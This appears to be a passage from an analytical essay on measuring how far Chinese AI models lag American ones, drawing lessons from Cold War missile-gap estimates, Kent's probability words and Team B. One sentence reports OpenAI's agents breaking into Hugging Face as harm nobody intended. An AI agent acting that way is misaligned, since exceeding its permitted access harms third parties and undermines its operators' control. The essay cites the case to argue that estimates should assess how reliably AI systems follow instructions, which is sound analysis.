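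| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 3–6 | open-weight models and the frontier | not given |
| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | 6–7 | GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5 | not given |
| Autumn 2026 | Tom's Hardware | up to 9 | Chinese and Western models | projection, if restrictions work |
| October 2026 | Zhang Yaqin, in China Daily | 2–3 | Chinese and American models | the view of a Tsinghua University dean |

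Most of these figures are compatible because they measure different gaps. AISI compares models that anyone can download with models that only the developer can run. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. For now the two comparisons involve nearly the same models, since the best open weights are Chinese, but they will diverge if Alibaba and others keep their strongest models closed. An American company could also publish a strong open-weight model, which would shorten the lag AISI measures without helping China in particular.

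The figures measure the lag between the two sides' products, not between everything they have, because developers hold models back. CAISI's May chart, for example, leaves out Mythos Preview. The lag between laboratories could be longer or shorter.

Random error is a small part of the uncertainty. CAISI estimated that GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, give or take about 40. If V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, American developers had gained those 460 points in roughly eight months, or 58 points a month. At that rate, the margin of error is about three weeks, whereas using DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks instead of CAISI's changes the estimated lead by six months.

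Testers also measure most of these lags by looking backwards. They take the rival's newest model, find the earliest leading model that did as well, and subtract the release dates. Epoch AI must have used a different method for GLM-5.3, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about a month after Z.ai released that model. Comparing a model with a later one requires converting the difference in scores into months by assuming a rate of progress.

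A lag measured by looking back can't include an ability that the rival doesn't have yet. AISI warns that its four-to-seven-month figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Three months later, K3 still couldn't complete the last step of a browser attack. The lag for that ability was at least three months and still growing, like the American lead in atomic bombs in 1948. An analyst should record it as "more than three months" and leave it out of any average.

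Some publishers give the gap as a percentage. According to China Daily, Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in March, and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Tom's Hardware reported that on Artificial Analysis's index the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28 percent. Such percentages depend on where the scale starts. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro was 37 percent behind GPT-5.5, but adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce that to 20 percent without changing any model's chance of solving a task.

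### Kimi K3 in July and in September

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Axios declared America's lead gone, relying on two Arena rankings. K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. It also finished above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking and cost 40 percent less to use. Axios noted that American officials had taken comfort from estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead, and quoted an analyst who expected a "code red" at some companies.

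If these reports and CAISI's spring estimate were both right, Chinese developers had gone from eight months behind to about one month behind in under three months, covering nearly ten months of American progress. More likely, Arena and CAISI were measuring different things. On the browser-attack benchmark that the British and American institutes ran a week later, the leading American models averaged 76 percent, more than twice K3's score.

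ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, tracks K3's rank on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 ranked third in the world shortly after release, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. Later in the autumn, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model, but well behind the best American models.

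A model usually ranks highest and gets the most coverage in the weeks after its release, when its competitors are older. Rank also doesn't show the size of the gap, since six models could pass K3 by one point each or by twenty. The July headlines fairly described Arena's rankings that week, but an estimate of the American lead based on them would have been misleading by September.

### How long an estimate stays good

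The task lengths that METR calls time horizons allow a rough calculation of how quickly an estimate ages. METR found that they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while later estimates by UK AISI and Anthropic are closer to four months. If growth is steady, an old estimate is too low by

error factor = 2^(age of the estimate ÷ doubling time)

| Age of the estimate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
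| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 64 | 11 |
| 54 months | about 11,600 | about 210 |

The last row covers roughly the same time span as the forecast in NIE 11-8-59. An analyst could project growth instead of using an old estimate unchanged, but the two doubling times give projections that differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 55 after four and a half. With a gap that large, the longer projection would contain almost no information.

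The formula also gives the time after which an estimate should be replaced. If an error of 50 percent is tolerable, that time is 2.3 months for a doubling time of four months, or 4.1 months for a doubling time of seven. Testing is fast enough to meet this schedule. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 within about a month of its release, by which time the frontier would have moved by a factor of 1.2 at most.

An estimate of how far a rival lags can stay accurate longer than an estimate of its ability. If both sides improve at the same rate, a rival that was six months behind in January is still six months behind in June, and an analyst can work out its current ability from what the leader could do the previous December. This method fails if one side makes a sudden jump, as the American companies did on hacking in April.

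The same arithmetic converts a lag into a difference in ability. With a six-month lag, the leader's model can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the rival's if the doubling time is four months, and 1.8 times as long if it is seven. If the doubling time shortens, the lag can therefore shrink while the difference in ability grows, and an accurate headline about a narrowing gap could mislead. The midpoint of AISI's estimated lag fell from eight months in 2025 to 5.5 months in 2026. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four over the same period, the ratio of task lengths rose from 2.2 to 2.6. This is only an illustration, because AISI measures hacking and METR mostly measures software work.

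Task length is also a crude measure of danger. A model that handles tasks 2.8 times as long isn't 2.8 times as dangerous, and it may be no more dangerous if the rival's model can already do the relevant job.

### Whether a fast copier can take the lead

A short lag shows that a rival can soon match what the leader has released. It doesn't necessarily mean the rival is about to overtake, because a developer that learns mainly from a better model's answers needs that model to exist first. By this reasoning, K3 could get close to the American models of June but could not reach those of September until they came out.

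Some of the Chinese specialists quoted by China Daily partly agree. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, says China still lags in original innovation and demanding reasoning. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, wants more breakthroughs that start in China rather than improvements to existing methods. Anthropic thinks American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if Washington cuts off Chinese access to both chips and distillation. That forecast holds only if Chinese developers cannot make up the loss themselves.

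The Soviet bomb is a reason for caution about judging a country's engineers by a weapon they copied. The device tested in August 1949 closely followed the American plutonium bomb, whose design Soviet spies had obtained. An analyst who knew this could have concluded that Soviet engineers were good at copying and little else. Eight years later, the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched a satellite before the United States had done either.

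Copying can also help a follower take the lead later. Engineers who reproduce a method learn how it works, and the money they save can go into their own research. Anthropic says Chinese developers already use American models to help with AI research. If AI systems take over more of that research, a follower with access to released models will speed up too, though the leader will have newer models it hasn't released.

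An analyst therefore needs to judge separately how soon a rival will match an ability the leader has already released and how likely the rival is to reach a new ability first. The published lags are good evidence for the first judgement. The second depends more on the rival's computing power, its own discoveries and whatever it hasn't released. Recorded Future judged in 2025 that Chinese models might outperform American ones at times and in some sectors, but were unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030. Stanford's finding that the two countries' models have swapped places at the top of rankings since early 2025 fits the first half of that forecast. A Chinese model that gained an ability before any American model did would be much stronger evidence of a change in the lead, because there would have been no American model to distil that ability from.

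## Writing the estimate: which Cold War lessons still hold

Officials can do little with a table of lags that measure different things, so someone has to turn the figures, and the doubts about them, into a written judgement, as the Board of National Estimates did for Soviet missiles. The CIA later looked into why those estimates were so wrong.

### What the CIA blamed for the missile gap

In November 1968 Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed the missile-gap estimates so that the Director could discuss them with the incoming Nixon administration. His review survives in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He mainly blamed a lack of evidence. American intelligence couldn't get past Soviet security, and the United States had so little experience with its own long-range missiles that analysts struggled to interpret the evidence they had.

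Stoertz attached a briefing note that Sherman Kent had dictated in February 1961 but never issued. Kent was confident about the missile itself, because American instruments had detected nearly every successful test. But he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal", and wrote that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers because the ICBM seemed too great a threat to leave out.

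The analysts based those numbers on a fast build-up because they knew that Soviet industry could build ICBMs and thought Soviet leaders would want a large force soon. Stoertz concluded that the analysts had expected a much faster and smoother build-up than the leaders had probably approved. The analysts had also reasoned, correctly, that a lack of evidence for launch sites didn't prove there were none, but this allowed them to keep a high estimate through two years of fruitless searching.

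Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA estimator, explains in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought it was prudent. An underestimate could lead to defeat, whereas an overestimate would only mean spending more on defence than necessary.

The public alarm came from a comparison that the intelligence agencies didn't make. Politicians and officials compared the missiles the agencies expected the Soviets to have with the missiles the American government was planning, which is how CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* defines the gap. The Soviet forecast was a guess, and Washington was still changing the American plan. According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

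Bird and Bird also blame self-interest, since the largest overestimates came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had an interest in low figures, and their figures were closest to the truth. An analyst's interest is a reason to check an estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

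### Lessons that hold

The warning against mirror-imaging holds, and Garthoff's best example is an estimate that was too low. In February 1960, while the agencies were projecting far too many ICBMs, they estimated that the Soviets needed 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets eventually deployed 709. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean and thought of Europe and Asia as peripheral, but Soviet leaders faced American and allied nuclear forces close to their borders. In 1963 the estimators admitted to "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was behind the times.

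An American analyst could make the same mistake about AI. American developers compete to have the most capable model, so the analyst may judge a Chinese model by its distance from the best American one, even though a Chinese developer that is short of chips may care more about cost. CAISI compared the price of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and across all seven it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. An analyst who looks only at ability might see V4 Pro as a failed attempt to match GPT-5.5, when DeepSeek may have had a different goal. A guess based on what one's own side does can still be right, as the 1951 guess about Soviet biological weapons was, but that basis shouldn't make anyone more confident in it.

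Analysts should also still compare like with like, setting public models against public models and held-back models against held-back ones. There is usually no evidence for the second comparison, in which case the estimate should leave it blank. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Z.ai's model was four to seven months behind the frontier. He counted from the date of public release and ignored Mythos-class models, features that GLM-5.2 lacked, and its weaker ability to generalise. Because he stated these choices, readers who disagree with one know which way to adjust the figure.

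Ranges and named dissents are still worthwhile, provided the analysts explain where the ends of a range come from. The agencies did this well in the September 1961 National Intelligence Estimate, which forecast 75 to 125 ICBM launchers for mid-1963. They assumed eight launchers at each complex. For the low figure they started from 10 existing launchers and supposed that the Soviets were building six complexes and would begin two more that year. For the high figure they started from 25 launchers, with eight complexes under construction and four more to come:

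low: 10 + (6 + 2) × 8 = 74

high: 25 + (8 + 4) × 8 = 121

They rounded these to 75 and 125, and the true number, 91, fell between them. Anyone who later learned that the Soviets were building only five complexes could have quickly corrected the forecast. By contrast, the agencies' 1970 estimate gave several possible future forces, ranging from 1,350 to 2,100 launchers. The actual number was within that range too, but Garthoff thinks the range was too wide to be of much use.

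Dissents are useful even though no agency is reliably right. The Air Force was badly wrong about 1961. In 1964 it dissented again, forecasting 600 to 900 launchers for mid-1970, while the main text forecast 400 to 700. The Soviets had 1,371, so the Air Force was closer but still much too low. CAISI's public reports have no dissenting footnotes. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI prints Z.ai's own claims beside its findings and comments on them, but readers can't tell whether another American agency disagreed.

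Sherman Kent's rule that words of probability should have fixed meanings also holds. In March 1951 the agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour, which startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He proposed a set of fixed meanings in his 1964 essay "Words of Estimative Probability", and the American intelligence agencies now have a similar official scale.

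| Phrase | Kent, 1964 | Official American scale today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% |
| very likely | not used | 80–95% |
| probable, likely | 63–87% | 55–80% |
| about even | 40–60% | 45–55% |
| probably not, unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% |
| very unlikely | not used | 5–20% |
| almost certainly not, almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% |

CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it, but did not define "probably". A reader could take it to mean a probability of 55 to 87 percent, depending on which scale they use. CAISI also wrote that the model was "probably" more resistant than other open-weight models to attacks that hijack an agent, but the executive summary called it "potentially more robust". Readers can't tell whether "potentially" is meant to be weaker.

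Analysts need to state their confidence separately from the number, because they can become surer of a number without changing it. In September 1961 the agencies repeated their June figure of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers and wrote that they now made the estimate "with greater assurance".

Analysts of AI can also find out sooner whether they use words like "likely" accurately. The agencies had to wait over three years to check a 1960 forecast for mid-1963, but an estimate of a lag can be checked within months. If an institute uses "likely" for 40 judgements on the official scale, between 22 and 32 should turn out to be right, and 38 would mean its analysts are too cautious.

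### Lessons that hold in a changed form

Cold War analysts learned to separate what a rival could do from what it intended to do. In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap because the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. According to Parkinson and Potter, this was the change of yardstick that Senator Johnson complained about. Analysts could go wrong with either approach. The agencies overestimated Soviet missile numbers in 1960 partly because they knew what Soviet factories could produce, and underestimated them a few years later because they thought the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack.

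For AI, analysts should still assess capabilities and intentions separately, but the assessment of intentions has to cover more. A company and its government may want different things, and either can change its plans without building anything, so a change of intention gives little warning. An AI system can also do harm that nobody intended, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An estimate of a rival's AI should therefore cover how reliably its systems follow instructions, which analysts did not have to ask about a missile in its silo.

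The advice to look for an observation that would settle the question also needs changing. Satellite photographs settled the missile gap question because they could show that a suspected site was empty. Bird and Bird point out that the agencies had to prove the absence of a large force, which required pictures of every likely area. Even incomplete coverage helped, because analysts knew how much was missing. By September 1961 they had found five confirmed or possible missile complexes and claimed good coverage of just over half the likely territory. If the other half was similar, there were probably about five more.

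Nobody can make this calculation for hidden AI models, because there is no map showing how much is left to search. Analysts should instead choose narrower questions that a test can settle. They can find out within days of each release whether any Chinese open-weight model can take full control of a browser's software in a standard test, but they may never find out whether China has a secret model better than GPT-6. They can include both questions in an estimate, but should state that no planned observation would answer the second.

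The rule against extrapolating from production capacity is partly out of date. In 1959 the agencies based the low and high ends of their missile estimate on the output of one and two factories, but the Soviets used very little of that capacity. Chinese AI companies are short of computing power and have paying customers waiting, so they are unlikely to leave many chips idle. The number of chips they have is therefore a better guide to how much computing they do than Soviet factory capacity was to the size of the missile force.

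Chips are still a poor guide to how good the models are. In 1947 analysts trusted their estimate of Soviet uranium ore and so underrated the Soviet bomb project. Counting Nvidia chips could lead to a similar mistake. *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 runs on Chinese-made chips, which that count would miss.

Capacity figures can also show that an estimate is too high. Roland Inlow, the CIA's missile analyst, used American experience to estimate that a force of 500 Soviet ICBMs would require many factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000. The agencies had found no sign of work on that scale. An analyst who believes a rival is running millions of copies of a model can do the same check by asking which data centres could have enough electricity to run them.

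### Why a later count may never come

AI analysts can't expect, as Cold War estimators could, that better evidence will eventually expose their mistakes. The agencies could later establish how many launchers the Soviets had in 1961 because the launchers had stayed where they were, and the Soviets couldn't have removed every trace of them. If a company trains a model, uses it privately for six months and then deletes it, outsiders may never learn what it could do.

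Open-weight models are a partial exception, since a new test of V4 Pro in 2028 could show how much CAISI missed in 2026.

Even in the Cold War, a corrected count didn't lead to good forecasts. After 1961 the agencies had an accurate count of Soviet ICBMs, but they underestimated future numbers for most of the decade. In 1965 they forecast 500 to 800 launchers for mid-1970, well under the 1,371 the Soviets deployed. Garthoff believes these low forecasts contributed to the alarm of the 1970s, when officials came to suspect that the Soviets wanted much more than deterrence.

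### Team B

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, shared this suspicion. In August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, asked President Ford to order a "competitive analysis" of the agencies' estimates. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, put him off. The next year the Board asked again, and the new Director, George H. W. Bush, agreed. Three panels of outsiders, known together as Team B, studied the same data as the agencies. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* lists their subjects as the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet defences against American bombers, and Soviet objectives.

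The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel on objectives, which became famous. Arms Control Wonk (2012) lists Paul Nitze, Paul Wolfowitz, General Daniel Graham and William Van Cleave among its members, all chosen from people "not known for underestimating the Soviet threat". The panel accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, arguing that American analysts believed neither side could win a nuclear war and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. Pipes argued in a magazine article the next year that the Soviet Union thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), a sympathetic introduction to the report, also criticizes analysts for looking at each Soviet weapon in isolation, and argues that some of the same faults persist in American assessments.

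Part of this criticism was fair. Garthoff, who doesn't share Team B's view of Soviet intentions, also found that mirror-imaging had led the agencies to underestimate Soviet forces. But Team B often replaced the agencies' assumptions with worse ones. It predicted that the Soviets would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. Garthoff adds that the Soviets deployed the Backfire for targets in Europe and Asia, as the CIA had expected. Team B also suggested that the Soviets might have deployed a system for detecting submarines without sound, though it had found no evidence of one.

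Anne Cahn, who worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the late 1970s, later reviewed Team B's specific claims about weapons and concluded that "they were all wrong". The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes her and Bush's conclusion that the approach "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy". A 1989 CIA review found that from the mid-1970s the agencies had repeatedly overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their missiles, so Team B was urging them further in the wrong direction.

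The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) examined the A-B procedure without judging who was right about the Soviets. The senators approved of outside review and found the two technical panels useful because both sides had learned something. But they found that the objectives panel represented only one shade of opinion, which made its result "predetermined". The panel also spent much of its time attacking old estimates instead of writing new ones. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous outsiders, and someone leaked a one-sided account to the press. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise a cover for political pressure on the estimate.

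Team B's reports had a lasting influence. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes the view that they became the intellectual basis for the "window of vulnerability", the later claim that Soviet missiles could soon destroy American missiles in their silos. Militarist Monitor campaigns against hawkish foreign policy, so its account of motives is partisan.

A rival-team exercise would be easier to run well on AI than on Soviet missiles, as long as the teams worked on questions that tests can answer. Team B couldn't launch a Soviet missile to check its accuracy, but two teams can both download V4 Pro and test it. One could try to get the highest score from it while the other looked for signs that its training data contained the test answers. If they agreed on the scoring beforehand, they would produce a measurement instead of a debate. The difference between their scores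 would also show how much elicitation matters.

A panel on what the Chinese leadership wants from AI would have the same weaknesses as the objectives panel. Paul Warnke, an arms-control official, thought it impractical to expect useful results from an independent analysis of objectives, even if outside experts could help assess weapons. His objection may be too strong, since someone has to judge intentions. But the choice of members matters more when no test can prove them wrong. Many of the best-informed outsiders on Chinese AI work for American companies that would gain or lose from export controls, so a fair panel would need people with interests on both sides.

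### Estimates that anyone can challenge

Government estimates of Soviet missiles were secret, and the public heard about them from officials, politicians and leaks. Four days after the agencies issued the September 1961 estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had helped promote the missile gap, published its main conclusion in the Washington Post. By contrast, CAISI publishes its assessments of Chinese models on its website, with the scores, margins of error and most of the methods.

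Critics can respond quickly to an estimate because they have other data to compare it with, whereas a sceptical journalist in 1960 had no second set of Soviet missile data. The Decoder, for example, compared CAISI's V4 Pro chart, which it read as showing a widening gap, with a chart from Artificial Analysis that showed a steadier one.

The two charts may disagree less than they seem to. In its text, CAISI puts the lead at roughly eight months and doesn't say that it is growing. If the best American models once improved by 30 points a month on CAISI's scale and now improve by 58, an eight-month lag would have grown from 240 points to 464. An estimate that the gap is widening should specify whether the gap is measured in months or points.

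Publication also has drawbacks. A developer can read which tests it failed and train its next model to do better on them, which makes the private tests more important. Garthoff complains that Cold War analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed and ignored the possibility that American estimates, and the weapons Washington bought because of them, would change what the Soviets did. A published AI estimate can have this effect much faster. If Chinese officials read that their best model is eight months behind, they may spend more on computing power, and the next estimate will then partly reflect their reaction to this one.

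### A sample estimate for May 2026

The draft below uses only evidence public by 5 May 2026, mainly CAISI's assessment of V4 Pro. Its probability words follow the official US scale. Anyone writing it after that date knows what happened next, so comparing the draft with later evidence can show whether this form of estimate is useful but can't prove the forecast was skilful.

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
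| Question | How many months behind the best American model is the best Chinese one, counting only models that the public can use? |
| Lower bound | Chinese developers can build a model about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download V4 Pro and check. |
| Range | The lag is likely to be 5 to 9 months. |
| Hacking | The lag in hacking is likely to be at least as long as the overall lag, because V4 Pro did poorly on CAISI's hacking test. |
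| Trend | The evidence does not show whether the lag is growing. |
| Held-back models | At least one Chinese developer very likely has an unreleased model stronger than V4 Pro. There is no basis for estimating how much stronger. |
| Confidence | Moderate. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, but it is almost the only independent source, and outsiders can't repeat all its tests. |
| Dissent | One analyst estimates 2 to 5 months. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, a model from February, on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests, and a scaffold designed for it might raise its other scores. |
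| Expiry | 15 July 2026, or the day a Chinese developer releases a stronger model, if that is earlier. |
| What would change it | A shorter lag if a Chinese model matches Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test, or if another institute gets much higher scores from V4 Pro. Lower confidence if Chinese developers stop publishing weights. |

The high end is CAISI's eight months plus about three weeks of random error, rounded up. The low end is halfway between CAISI's eight months and the two months that DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggest. Halfway is a judgement, and a reader who gives no weight to DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks would raise the low end to about seven months. The estimate expires ten weeks after the draft, which is roughly how long task lengths take to grow by half if they double every four months.

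### What the evidence showed by July

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the sample estimate came up for review a month early. For most of the next month, the public had little evidence except Z.ai's own claims and rankings such as Artificial Analysis's, which placed GLM-5.2 fourth. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and, according to its summary page, released it on 17 July, two days after the estimate would have expired.

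The main forecast was right. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, so the lag was within the forecast range of 5 to 9 months and outside the dissenting range. The judgement on held-back models also looks sound. Z.ai released a stronger model only six weeks after the draft, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 ten weeks after it. But nobody outside the companies knows whether either model was already better than V4 Pro in early May.

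The judgement on hacking was wrong. CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which put it about four months behind, and AISI estimated four to seven months. The draft had treated a weakness in one company's model as a weakness of the whole country. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was poor at hacking, but that was little evidence of what Z.ai's engineers could do. An analyst could have avoided this mistake by writing only that V4 Pro was weak at hacking.

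The apparent fall in the lag from eight months to six may come partly from a change in CAISI's tests. Between the two estimates, CAISI dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects, from the overall score. On seven of the eight benchmarks for which CAISI listed both models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other, and GLM-5.2 was ahead on five of those seven. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only on a hacking benchmark, where it scored 39 percent against V4 Pro's 32. AISI's finding that open-weight models had narrowed the gap also concerned only hacking. An analyst should put both models on the same version of the scale before reporting that the lag has shrunk.

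### How the common failures show in a finished estimate

A reader who can't see the raw evidence can still find many mistakes in the text of an estimate.

| Failure | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Mirror-imaging | The text explains the rival's choices by what the analyst's own side would do, or calls them puzzling. |
| Worst case presented as the best estimate | There is one high figure and no separate figure for the most likely case. |
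| Unlike things compared | A lag appears without the names and release dates of the two models. |
| Weak elicitation | A score appears without the scaffold, token limit and number of attempts. |
| One firm taken for a country | A sentence about "China" depends on tests of a single model. |
| Capacity taken for force | A number of chips leads straight to a military effect. |
| One source counted twice | Several citations lead back to the same set of tests. |
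| Silence used as proof | "No evidence" is a reason for a high figure instead of a wide range. |
| Changed yardstick | The figure differs from the last one, and the text doesn't mention whether the tests changed. |
| No possible error | The range is so wide, or the wording so vague, that any outcome would fit. |
| No expiry | The text describes the rival in the present tense without a date. |

Another failure, revising a forecast too slowly, shows only when a reader compares several estimates. Stoertz wrote that after 1957 the estimators meant to adjust their early forecasts gradually. The CIA's figure for mid-1961 then dropped in steps as the evidence for a large force failed to appear. Analysts who expect their next figure to be lower have a reason to lower the current one, so a long run of small changes in the same direction suggests they are protecting an old number. The Senate committee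 recommended that each estimate point out what had changed since earlier ones, including any findings that made them wrong. An institute that assesses several models a year would soon have a long enough series for outsiders to check.
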